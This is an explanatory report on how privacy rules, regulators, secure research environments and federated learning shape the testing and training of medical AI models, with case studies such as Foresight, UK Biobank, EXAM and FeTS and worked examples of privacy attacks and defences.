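Access rules surely push some researchers towards testing chatbots on exam questions. A doctor can give a chatbot 200 of them in an afternoon without asking anyone's permission. To use 200 discharge notes, she needs her hospital's agreement, usually a review board's approval, and a service that can legally receive the notes.

Even if every patient had consented, exam questions would still be easier to use than real notes because they come with an answer key. With real notes, clinicians have to read each chart and decide what the right answer was, and two of them may disagree. At least a quarter of the studies in Chen and colleagues' review had a sample of fewer than 30. Real-patient studies made up less than a quarter of the total, so some of these small studies must have used exam questions or invented cases, which are practically unlimited.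 A shortage of time or ambition explains their small samples better than HIPAA does.

Limited access to old records explains even less of the shortage of randomized trials. Of the 1,048 studies that used real patient data, and so already had access to it, only 19 were randomized trials. A trial enrols new patients or clinicians, and needs funding and a hospital willing to change how it works for some months.

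Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. One check would be to compare studies of open models, which researchers can run where patient records are stored, with studies of models that run only on a company's servers. If access rules were the main obstacle, the studies of open models should use real patient records much more often.

### Authorized devices with few trials

For medical devices, an outsider usually can't get the product without buying it, so most of the evidence has to come from the manufacturer. There isn't much. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025:

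| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the public registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. One had an academic sponsor and one was a partnership, so almost none of this evidence is independent evaluation. Twenty-eight trials mainly tested the device's accuracy or its effect on an indirect measure. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants.

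The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would miss any trial that began after a device was on the market. They probably left out MASAI, a large Swedish randomized trial of AI support for reading mammograms. They cite it, but none of the trials they list took place only in a single country outside the United States. They also searched only for registered trials, and manufacturers may have run others without disclosing them. Even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would have no such test.

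The FDA may have seen evidence that isn't public. As the research team pointed out in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the agency has monitoring mechanisms that aren't public. Clinicians and independent testers can't read the results.

### Privacy barriers, or no duty to produce evidence

Manufacturers can fairly argue that privacy rules make good evidence expensive. A test at ten hospitals may take ten contracts and several ethical reviews. Finding out whether patients lived longer means linking their scans to later admissions and deaths, often at other institutions, and that normally requires identifiable records. Until recently, the FDA also expected companies that relied on routine records to submit data on individual patients, which many large databases can't supply.

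The alternative explanation for the scarcity of trials is that nobody requires manufacturers to run them. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, by showing that they resemble an existing product, usually without a prospective trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors reward a start-up more for FDA clearance than for evidence that patients benefit, that insurers cover cleared devices with or without that evidence, and that software may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. They didn't measure how much each of these factors matters, and they had no comparison group of devices without AI.

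Their figures allow a rough test of whether privacy is the main obstacle. If it were, radiology should have the highest share of devices with trials, because its images are among the easiest records to de-identify and share. But only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiology and 6 of 62 in neurology. Only anesthesiology had a lower share, with no trials for its 22 devices. This pattern is the opposite of what the privacy explanation predicts, although the numbers of trials are small and a prospective trial depends less on shared records than a retrospective test does.

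HIPAA and GDPR also apply to drug trials, and GDPR seems to have made some of them harder to run. Companies still test new drugs on thousands of patients and follow them for years, because they can't sell the drugs otherwise. The lack of a legal requirement therefore explains the missing trials of AI devices better than privacy rules do.

Even if the FDA required every manufacturer to run a trial, an independent tester such as a university would still need the software from the manufacturer and suitable records from a hospital to check the result, and either could refuse.

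### The FDA's change on real-world evidence

In December 2025 the FDA removed one of the manufacturers' obstacles. It announced that for certain device submissions it would accept real-world evidence, which comes from data that hospitals, insurers and registries collect routinely, without always requiring identifiable data on individual patients. The FDA said this would open up sources including cancer registries, insurance claims and networks of health records. More than 250 device authorizations since 2016 had already included real-world evidence, but the rate had levelled off. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions* that reviewers will judge the strength of the evidence for each application separately.

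FDA's guidance, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), is more modest than the announcement. It is not binding, does not change the standards of evidence, and does not require anyone to use real-world data. Privacy law still applies in full. The possible uses listed in the guidance include training an AI device and monitoring it once it is on sale.

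The FDA began applying the guidance on 17 February 2026. At an FDA town hall the next day, an official said companies should send a study protocol finished before anyone analyses the outcomes, a report on the study, and an assessment of whether the data are relevant and reliable, including whether the patients resemble those who will use the device. If companies follow this advice, the FDA will learn more about test patients than its public summaries usually disclose.

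The change could help a company with a sepsis model, which could ask a network of hospitals to run the model and submit their combined results, so that the company never receives a named record. But combined results give the FDA's reviewers less to check. They could not recalculate the AUC using only scores from before the first blood culture, which is how the Michigan researchers found that Epic's first model was barely better than guessing. An independent tester gains even less, because the guidance doesn't require the company to publish its results or let anyone else run the model.

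## Trusted research environments: bringing the analyst to the data

An independent tester who can't persuade a hospital to send its records may be able to analyse them where they are held. A trusted research environment is a controlled computer system in which approved people analyse records they cannot take out. The data holder logs who opens the records and decides which results leave. In principle this gives outsiders much more data to test on, with less risk of a leak. But two prominent British environments have had serious problems since 2025, one over whether a project was allowed and the other over records that got out.

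### One project, from application to release

Suppose a team in Leeds has built a sepsis model and wants to test it on records from hospitals across England. The team applies to the data holder, explaining its question, the variables it needs, who will do the work and how patients might benefit. A committee reviews the application, the team's institution and the data holder sign an agreement, and the analysts take a course on handling confidential data.

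Staff at the environment then prepare an extract. In NHS England's environment, they replace the NHS number with a code and remove names, addresses and dates of birth, but leave the other fields unchanged, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). The analysts log in from Leeds and see the remote computer's screen in a window. They can write and run programs there, but they can't copy files to their own laptops. They ask staff to import their model. They could not test a model that runs only on a company's servers unless the company agreed to install a copy there in the environment.

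Some weeks later the team has an AUC and a table of missed cases, and asks to take both out. A staff member checks them first. The AUC comes from 40,000 patients and identifies nobody. But one cell of the table shows 3 missed cases among men over 85 at a small hospital, and someone who knew the ward might recognise the patients. The staff member also compares the table with earlier releases. If one table shows 61 missed cases in a region and another, which leaves out a single village, shows 60, anyone can subtract to isolate the case from that village. The team merges some age groups, the staff member releases the table, and the team publishes it.

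British environments usually organise these controls under the Five Safes, a framework that statisticians at the Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s.

| Control | What the data holder has to settle | In the Leeds project |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Whether this is a proper use of the records | The committee approves a test of one sepsis model |
| Safe people | Whether these researchers will keep to the rules | Trained analysts, each with a personal login |
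| Safe data | How much the records reveal by themselves | Codes replace names and NHS numbers |
| Safe settings | Whether the system prevents copying | A remote screen with no way to save files elsewhere |
| Safe outputs | Whether the results could identify anyone | A checker has the small age groups merged |

A strong control in one row can't make up for a missing one in another. For example, a project can be improper even if security is excellent, and an analyst can lend a colleague a password even if the committee that approved the work was careful.

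### OpenSAFELY: sending code instead of people

The Leeds analysts can view the records in their extract. An analyst who knew that a neighbour had a pacemaker fitted in March and broke her hip in June could probably find her record. Most environments rely on training, contracts and logs to deter such searches.

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse GP records while mostly preventing them from seeing individual patients' data. A group at the University of Oxford built it with partners in 2020 to study COVID-19, and it runs inside the data centres of the two companies that store nearly all of England's GP records. A researcher writes a program and tests it on dummy data, which has the right columns but invented patients. The system then runs the program on the real records, and the researcher receives only tables and charts that trained checkers have approved. OpenSAFELY's rules require removing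 counts of seven or fewer and rounding the rest to the nearest five. It also publishes the code and a log of what ran, so outsiders can compare what a team did with what it had permission to do.

OpenSAFELY users cannot see the patient records, which makes some work harder. If one hospital reports a blood test in different units, an analyst who can see the records may notice within minutes, but an OpenSAFELY user has to anticipate the problem and write code to check for it. This is tolerable in a study of risk factors but much less suited to training a large neural network, because developers inspect failures repeatedly and need specialised chips for days at a time. GP records also lack the hourly measurements that a hospital sepsis model needs.

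In 2025 NHS England told GP practices that it would soon instruct them to make data available through OpenSAFELY for research beyond COVID-19 (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

### Waiting times, costs and computing

Few waiting times have been published, and they measure different things. In a document that medConfidential's complaint quotes, a consortium that studies heart disease and COVID-19 in NHS England's environment reported an average of one month from a project's submission to a decision. Taylor and colleagues reported in *BMJ Open* in 2021 that they had spent two and a half years getting linked national records on congenital heart disease. Their figure covers much more than one committee's decision, because they had to deal with several data holders and wait for the linkage.

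The consortium was fast partly because a single umbrella agreement let its own committee approve each project. NHS England ended that arrangement in June 2025 and sent the pending projects to its independent Advisory Group for Data. medConfidential reports that the group did not support most of them at first, although the consortium's committee had already approved them. Some of the objections may have been about paperwork, but part of the speed seems to have come from less scrutiny.

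Fees are modest by the standards of medical research. UK Biobank, for instance, has charged most teams between £3,000 and £9,000 for three years of access, plus computing costs.

Computing power is a tighter limit for training large models, since the chips have to be inside the environment with the records. The clearest example is Foresight, a model of patient histories that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on NHS records. In *Foresight-SDE*, Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues write that the previous bottleneck was getting access to computing power and large-scale records together. They overcame it by setting up the first cluster of several graphics processors in NHS England's environment, with support from Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks.

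Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025), in *Foresight*, report that the model has 243 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and that a small cluster of eight Nvidia A10 chips trained it in four days. Renting a comparable machine from a cloud company for that long would cost about $2,000. The expensive part must have been the approvals, engineering and staff time needed to put the cluster where the records were held.

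By comparison, the largest version of GatorTron, with 8.9 billion parameters, needed 992 faster chips for about six days. Eight of those chips would have needed about two years. A team in a secure environment can therefore train a respectable model on coded events, but it can't train a very large one on free text unless somebody pays for far more hardware.

### Why a model is harder to release than a table

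A checker can see that a 3 in a table describes three people, but can't inspect a trained model the same way. None of Foresight's 243 million parameters describes a patient by itself, but together they might reproduce part of a patient's history.

Some simple models contain patient records. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a new patient's outcome by finding the most similar past patients, so it must store their data, and releasing the model releases the dataset. A neural network can also memorize unusual records, even though it doesn't store a list of them.

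medConfidential gives an example of what an attacker might start from. A woman who has given birth three times almost certainly has a unique combination of delivery dates, and those dates stay in the coded data. Suppose an attacker knows the dates, enters the three births into a model, and asks what else happened to this patient. The model gives a high probability to a psychiatric admission in 2021. It may have learned that such admissions are common among similar women, in which case the answer is a guess about her. If the probability is far higher than in a second model trained without her record, the first model has probably memorized it. The attack would work less well on a model that encodes time coarsely, and Ellershaw and colleagues' slides give only years as examples of how Foresight represents absolute time.

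Membership inference aims more narrowly to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. Suppose an attacker holds the records of 2,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. The attacker flags everyone whose record the model predicts suspiciously well, which catches 300 of the 1,000 who were in the data and 230 of the 1,000 who weren't. The attacker's advantage is 30% − 23% = 7 percentage points. But only 300 of the 530 flags (57%) are correct, so the attacker can't be at all sure about any one person.

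The harm from correctly inferring that someone's records were used to train a model depends on the training data. The inference reveals a diagnosis if the records came from an HIV clinic, but almost nothing if they covered nearly everyone in England. In the latter case, memorization is the more serious worry.

Tests on health models have found mostly small leaks of patient data. Lehman and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had trained a BERT model on MIMIC notes with invented names inserted, and that simple methods failed to recover which name went with which illness. The same year, Jagannatha and colleagues measured leakage of up to 7% from clinical language models under membership inference attacks. Larger models and those that generate text leaked more. In 2025, Tonekaboni and colleagues found that a model trained on coded records leaked more about a patient when the attacker already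 knew more. An attacker who needs a dozen of a patient's test results to extract one more already has most of the record, so the patients most at risk are probably those with rare conditions.

Foresight learned from some 10 billion events, or about 40 for every parameter, so it is too small to have stored most people's histories. But a model may memorize an unusual patient's history even when it generalizes from everyone else's. medConfidential complained that the researchers had not worked out how they would prove the model contained no personal data. Nobody could sensibly approve its release without such a test.

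In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim anonymity, the developer has to show that the chance of extracting training data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Under the opinion, which doesn't bind Britain, regulators should judge this case by case and can consider evidence from simulated attacks.

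In March 2025 the NIH told researchers not to share generative models trained on its controlled-access human genomic data, or keep them after the project ends, because the models might leak the data. This rule is easier to apply than the EDPB's test because it requires no measurement, but it also prevents outsiders from downloading such a model and checking it.

Developers have options between releasing a model openly and withholding it. Stanford gave researchers access to its model of patient histories only under an agreement, much as researchers must accept one to use MIMIC's records. Developers can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

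medConfidential proposes a different solution in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), also by medConfidential. Researchers should test a model inside the environment and release what they learn from it, and the model should stay where it is. The group's example is the finding that the steroid dexamethasone helps some COVID-19 patients, which doctors could use without ever seeing the data. That works when the discovery fits in a sentence. A forecasting model makes a separate prediction for each patient from thousands of variables, and a hospital can't use it at the bedside unless it has the model or can send the patient's record to it.

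### Foresight: a secure setting and a disputed purpose

Foresight used pandemic data that NHS England had collected from GPs, along with hospital admission, vaccination and other records. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports about 57 million people (51 million in the researchers' poster) and over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. Like Epic's Comet, the model learns to predict the next event in a patient's history. The researchers called the data broad but shallow, and hoped to add blood tests, scans and notes.

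Their testing plan was good. They intended to predict about 1,500 diseases, both during 2023 and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection, and compare the results with those of a simple statistical model. They would measure calibration as well as AUC, and report results by age, sex and ethnicity, which many developers of authorized devices don't do.

The project became widely known in May 2025 through a publicity campaign that included supportive quotes from two cabinet ministers. On 29 May a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner and to pause the work. The committee's members said that GPs had supplied their patients' records for COVID-19 research and had not known that anyone was using them to train an AI model.

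NHS England paused the project the same day, and the news came out in early June. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England also defended the work, saying that the researchers were approved and had worked inside the secure environment, and that NHS staff checked any results before they left that environment. It also said a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

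In a parliamentary answer on 30 June 2025, the health minister Baroness Merron said the advisory group's reviews took place in June 2020 and July 2021. Both dates are before work on Foresight began in 2023. The agreement let the consortium approve individual projects through an oversight committee that included an NHS representative, and neither of NHS England's successive independent data advisory groups reviewed the projects one by one. Merron listed 71 projects, and only Foresight was marked as on hold.

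medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner on 6 July. It argued that an approval given for emergency research in 2020 could not cover a general AI model begun three years later, and that the proper committees had never seen the project. The records were still personal data, it added, whatever the publicity claimed. Yet even medConfidential accepted that the model was sitting in a locked folder inside the environment, under NHS England's control. Nobody has shown that a single record leaked.

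The dispute was about the purpose for which the data was used. NHS England's *GP data for Consented Research Service* explains that the legal direction behind the pandemic GP data covers only COVID-19 purposes. The researchers can fairly say that they respected this limit. The project's official title described a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", their tests concerned the direct and indirect effects of the disease, and they repeated in their slides that the data was available only for COVID-19 research. medConfidential says the launch publicity barely mentioned the restriction, although Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* did report it.

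But two of the three aims in the slides were not about COVID-19. The first was to show that the NHS could train AI models at scale on national data, and the third was to stimulate debate about using that data for all patient care. The phrase "indirect effects" is also very broad. The pandemic delayed so many diagnoses and operations that a forecast of almost any disease in 2023 could count as a study of its effects. A limit that broad gives little assurance to the GPs who relied on it. On the public evidence, the tests look like COVID-19 research, but the model seems more general.

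The regulator's conclusions are known mainly from medConfidential, a party to the dispute that strongly dislikes Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute behind the consortium. medConfidential reports in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the Information Commissioner treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as legally responsible for the data. The Commissioner also accepted NHS England's view that this was a COVID-19 project, but found that NHS England's own rules had not been followed. The investigation report doesn't appear to be public.

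In August 2026 the researchers posted a preprint. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model and calculated overall measures of its performance, but they had not yet asked to take those figures out. The figures are therefore still inside the research environment, and outsiders can't learn whether the model predicts anything well. An AUC for 57 million people would identify nobody, and a checker could probably have approved its release in minutes. medConfidential is right to ask what evidence supported the enthusiastic claims made at the launch.

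The project was still paused in autumn 2026. According to medConfidential in November, the researchers had not submitted it to NHS England's normal approval process. Since 10 February 2026, new legal directions have allowed NHS England to use the pandemic GP data for other research, but only for patients who have explicitly agreed to join an approved study (NHS England, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, 2026). The directions don't help the researchers because nobody asked the patients in Foresight's data for their agreement.

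### How records left UK Biobank's platform

UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to research, and the projects had approval, but the platform didn't stop data from leaving.

Until mid-2024, approved researchers could download most of UK Biobank's coded data and work on their own computers. UK Biobank then moved nearly everyone onto a cloud platform and restricted downloads of individual records. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked whether those files contained individual records.

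In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings. Hallam (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW that one of them had data on 500,000 people, which is nearly the whole collection. An oversight committee's report from UK Biobank (2026) traces the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate who wasn't on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had done much the same. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but according to the report there was little chance to verify events independently.

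The files had no names, addresses or NHS numbers, but a buyer could still have tried to match the histories to people, and no contract would have forbidden it. The committee complained of a lack of hard evidence about the risk of re-identification and proposed commissioning research on it.

The download charge was no deterrent. medConfidential points out that the tabular data is only about 20 gigabytes and costs a couple of pounds to download. Output checks would have been a better obstacle. UK Biobank had already agreed in 2025 not to offer GP data through the platform until output checks were in place, but it had not applied the same condition to the data already on the platform.

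UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, including the thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong, and extended every project by six months. It planned a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first, according to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*. A small team would check results by hand from later in 2026, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. When hundreds of teams depend on one environment, a failure by three of them can stop all the others, which doesn't happen when each team has its own copy of the data.

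Separate copies have their own risks. Researchers have accidentally posted participants' data online along with their code. UK Biobank now scans for such files every day and has suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness. Files downloaded before 2024 are still on computers around the world. UK Biobank can demand that finished projects delete them, and can audit some of those projects, but it can't be certain that every copy is gone.

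### The European Health Data Space

The EU addresses the dispute over purpose by writing the permitted purposes into law. The European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025, and its rules on secondary use will apply to most kinds of data from 26 March 2029 and to some others, such as genomes, from 2031. The rules expressly allow training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems, but forbid uses such as advertising or setting insurance terms. A company in Munich planning a model like Foresight would still need a permit, but it would not have to justify the model as pandemic research.

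Each country has to set up at least one health data access body. A developer applies to this body for a permit, and if it grants one, hospitals and other data holders must supply the data. This is a large change from HIPAA and GDPR, under which the data holder can usually refuse. The developer then works in a secure environment, on anonymous data if that is enough and on pseudonymised data if not.

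The process could still be slow. The access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the data holder normally has three months to deliver the data, and the access body then has two more to make it available. The total is eight months, or fourteen if both three-month limits are extended to six. Finland has run a similar system since 2020, and Brück and colleagues found that registry permits there fell well below their earlier trend, which suggests that a central office doesn't by itself make research easier.

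Only non-personal data may leave the secure environment. A table can meet that condition after the usual checks, but the EDPB has left whether a trained model counts as anonymous to be decided case by case. If access bodies in two countries apply different tests, a developer might be allowed to export a model from Helsinki but not an identical one from Lyon. Companies will want to know whether they can export and sell a model before they spend months training it.

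Access is less certain for teams outside the EU. It depends on whether their own country gives European researchers comparable access, and GDPR's transfer rules still apply when someone in Boston views personal data on a server in France. The American university that wanted to test its model in Lyon, Munich and Helsinki may find it simplest to send the model to a European partner and get back only the results.

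Some countries were better prepared than others in 2026. Finland had years of experience, France had its Health Data Hub, and in October 2025 Germany's research data centre had begun taking applications to use insurance claims data. Many other countries were still building their access bodies, while a joint European project was writing the guidelines for them to follow.

With a permit under the new system, a university could get records from hospitals that would otherwise have ignored its requests, and use them to independently test any model it can download. But a vendor's model isn't health data, so the permit doesn't oblige the vendor to provide it.

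The university might have one way around this. Some hospitals store a model's alarms or scores in the patient's file, as Michigan did with Epic's model, and an access body could perhaps treat them as part of the health record. A tester with the scores, the outcomes and the time of each could repeat the Michigan analysis across a country without access to the software. Users of the system also have to publish their results, normally within 18 months of finishing, so a vendor that ran a test on this data could not lawfully withhold a disappointing result.

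## Federated learning: training and testing across hospitals without pooling records

In federated learning, records stay at each hospital instead of moving to a trusted research environment. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients' records and sends the updated model parameters to a server, which combines them. Hospitals can use a similar arrangement to test a finished model, which is simpler than training one and more useful to an independent tester.

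### One round of federated averaging

Researchers at Google published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. Suppose three hospitals use it to train a sepsis model. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends every hospital the same model, which is a list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, which changes the parameters.
3. Each hospital returns its new parameters and the number of patients it used.
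4. The server averages the parameters, giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of the patients, and the next round starts from the average.

The formula for the last step is

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k,

where w_k is the parameter from hospital k, n_k is its number of patients, and n is the total. Suppose the hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patients and return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the parameter that links a lactate result to the risk of sepsis. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.28. The server does the same for every other parameter, and the rounds continue until the model stops improving.

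The largest hospital dominates the result. If the smallest had returned 0.1 instead of 0.9, the average would have fallen only from 0.28 to 0.24. Weighting by size is reasonable if the hospitals have similar patients, because every patient counts equally, as in a pooled dataset. But if the smallest hospital is a cancer centre, the right value for its patients may be 0.9, and 0.28 would be far too low. Equal weights would give 0.53, but 500 patients would then count as much as 8,000.

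A study of Danish and Norwegian cancer registries may show this effect. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained one model on both countries' data and compared it with a separate model for each country. On Norwegian patients, the federated and Danish models both had an AUC of 0.791, while the Norwegian model had 0.802. The error margins suggest that Denmark had more patients, but they are also wide enough that the difference in AUC could be due to chance.

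Differences in coding cause more trouble than differences between patients. If one hospital records lactate in milligrams per decilitre and the others use millimoles per litre, its numbers are about nine times as large, so its model's lactate parameter should be about a ninth as large. Averaging the two parameters gives a value that is wrong for every hospital. An analyst with a pooled dataset would probably notice two clusters of lactate values, but nobody in a federated project sees both, so the hospitals have to agree on units and codes before they start.

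Researchers can partly compensate for differences between hospitals' patients. FedProx penalises a hospital's model for moving far from the shared one during local training. Hospitals can also fine-tune the final model on their own patients. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports results with both methods. For predicting death within a year, the AUC was 0.747 for models trained at single sites, 0.758 for the federated model and 0.762 for a pooled one. Pooling therefore raised the AUC by only 0.015 over single-site training, and federation achieved about three-quarters of that gain.

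### EXAM and FeTS

In 2020, twenty institutions on five continents trained EXAM, a model that used a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient with suspected COVID-19 would need over the next one to three days. The organisers began recruiting hospitals in June and released the model at the end of October, which was very fast for an international project on patient records.

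Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, reported an average AUC above 0.92 for their shared model, EXAM. On each hospital's own test patients, EXAM's AUC was on average 16% higher than that of a model the hospital had trained alone. On test patients from all the hospitals, it was 38% higher. The baseline was these single-hospital models, not a model trained on pooled records. Hospitals with few cases, or almost only mild ones, could hardly train a useful model alone, so part of the gain reflects weak baselines. EXAM also depended on an earlier public data release, since its X-ray component was first trained on Stanford's collection.

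The FeTS project (Federated Tumor Segmentation) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Only about 3 people in 100,000 develop it each year, so no hospital has many scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) describe in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* how 71 sites on six continents trained the model on scans from 6,314 patients.

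The paper's measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If the model and a doctor each mark 100 pixels and agree on 80, the score is 2 × 80/200 = 0.8. For the part of the tumour that surgeons target, the federated model's score was 33% higher than that of a model trained on 231 public cases. For the whole tumour, the paper reports an improvement of 23% in its abstract and 16% in its results.

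The federated model was trained on data from 27 times as many patients as the public one, so these gains show the value of more data. The researchers got that data through federation, but they didn't need all of it. An earlier version trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites did about as well on scans from hospitals that had taken no part in training. A combination of models that the four largest sites had each trained alone also did about as well on those scans.

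FeTS also showed how hard it is to find mistakes in data that nobody can view in one place. One hospital had drawn some tumour outlines wrongly, and the researchers traced subtler errors like these only after training, by looking for sites with unusually low scores. To make testing easier, they did pool scans from 332 cases at the hospitals they had kept out of training.

### The Cancer AI Alliance and other recent projects

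The largest recent project by number of patients appears to be the Cancer AI Alliance, which four American cancer centres formed with money and technical help from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The alliance's first eight projects use data from more than a million patients, according to *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four centres, describes a project to predict which patients need early radiation for cancer that has spread to their bones. Its researchers will finalise the model's design using their own records, then send it to the other centres, which will each train it on about 70% of their patients and test it on the remaining 30%. Clemens Grassberger, who leads the work, said he was still cautious because he had seen many approaches fail in 15 years. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and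 the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* describes the aim of the eight pilots as proof of concept, so the figure of a million patients shows how much data the network could use rather than what it has achieved so far.

In a Brazilian study of 21 hospitals, *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) compared federated and local models. The substantial gains went to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A large hospital may therefore gain little accuracy from joining a federated network, even though the other members most need its data.

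| Project | Sites | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM (2020) | 20 | 16,148 cases | Models trained at one site | AUC 16% higher on average at the hospital's own site |
| FeTS (2022) | 71 | 6,314 | Model trained on 231 public cases | Dice score 33% higher for the surgical target |
| Brazilian COVID-19 study (2025) | 21 | 17,022 | Models trained at one hospital | AUC higher by 0.06 for a neural network, 0.002 for logistic regression |
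| Cancer AI Alliance (2025–26) | 4 | Over 1 million | None yet in the March 2026 announcement | Eight pilots under way |

### Why most published projects are simulations

Few published federated learning studies have run on separate institutions' computers. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) found 25 real deployments among 772 studies, or 3.2%. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) found 6 among 68.

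In the other studies, researchers mostly divided data they already had into simulated hospitals and ran the method on one system. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but it bypasses the access problem that federated learning is supposed to solve, so the results can't show whether real hospitals would agree to take part.

Simulations also leave out practical obstacles. When hospitals in Heidelberg and Utrecht trained a model to outline children's organs for radiotherapy, their firewalls blocked direct communication. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes the workaround. In every training round, Heidelberg uploaded its model to a secure cloud drive, a program in Utrecht collected it for the server, and the new averaged model went back the same way. Pitsik and colleagues conclude that the main barriers are infrastructure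 and organisation, since the real deployments were generally almost as accurate as pooled training.

The wider evidence on accuracy is also favourable. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, collected 8,149 comparisons from 160 studies of federated learning and similar methods. Pooled training had higher accuracy in 78% of comparisons, but higher AUC in only 51%. Where both methods scored at least 0.80, the median advantage of pooling was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. Decentralised models had higher accuracy than models trained at one site in 83% of comparisons.

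Comparing federated learning with training at a single site is usually more relevant than comparing it with training on pooled records. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026), on a network linking one British and one Thai institution, argues that when law and institutional rules prevent pooling, the practical alternative is normally a study at one hospital. This argument is convincing for Britain and Thailand, but less so for two American hospitals that could have exchanged de-identified records and chose not to.

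### What a model update can reveal

Hospitals keep their records in federated learning, but the parameters they send are calculated from those records. Sometimes the server can work backwards.

Take a simple model, logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a parameter, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a hospital trains it for one step on one patient, with a lactate of 4.1 and a heart rate of 110. She developed sepsis, and the model had given her a 30% chance, so its error was 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The training step changes the constant in proportion to the error, and each other parameter in proportion to the error times the measurement:

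- constant: −0.7
- lactate: −0.7 × 4.1 = −2.87
- heart rate: −0.7 × 110 = −77

Anyone who receives these three numbers can divide the second and third by the first and recover 4.1 and 110 exactly.

With 500 patients, each number in the update is a sum over all of them, so the division gives only a blend of their records. For neural networks that read images, attackers start with a random picture and adjust it until it would produce the update they received. Such attacks work best when the update comes from few patients and few training steps, so a hospital that trains for many steps on thousands of patients is much safer than one that contributes five cases of a rare disease.

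*Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026) tested simulated reconstruction attacks on a sepsis model trained with data from three hospitals. The attacks could not recover patients' information, but a more sophisticated one might. The EXAM team found that accuracy hardly fell when only the largest 25% of the model changes were sent in each round. This gives an attacker less information, but it sets no limit on what the changes that are sent can reveal.

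Another defence, secure aggregation, hides each hospital's update from the server. In the earlier example, the weighted contributions were 0.16, 0.075 and 0.045. The first two hospitals agree on a secret random number, say 5, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The second and third do the same with 2. The server receives 5.16, −2.925 and −1.955, which hide the individual contributions but still add up to 0.28. However, the server can't inspect one hospital's update for errors or sabotage, and the finished model can still leak information about the training records, for instance through membership inference.

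### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from the update or the finished model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The formula means that adding or removing one patient can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a result would have a 10% chance without the woman's record. Ignoring δ, including her can raise that chance to at most 16.5% if ε is 0.5, and to at most 27% if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the formula puts no useful limit on the chance of this result.

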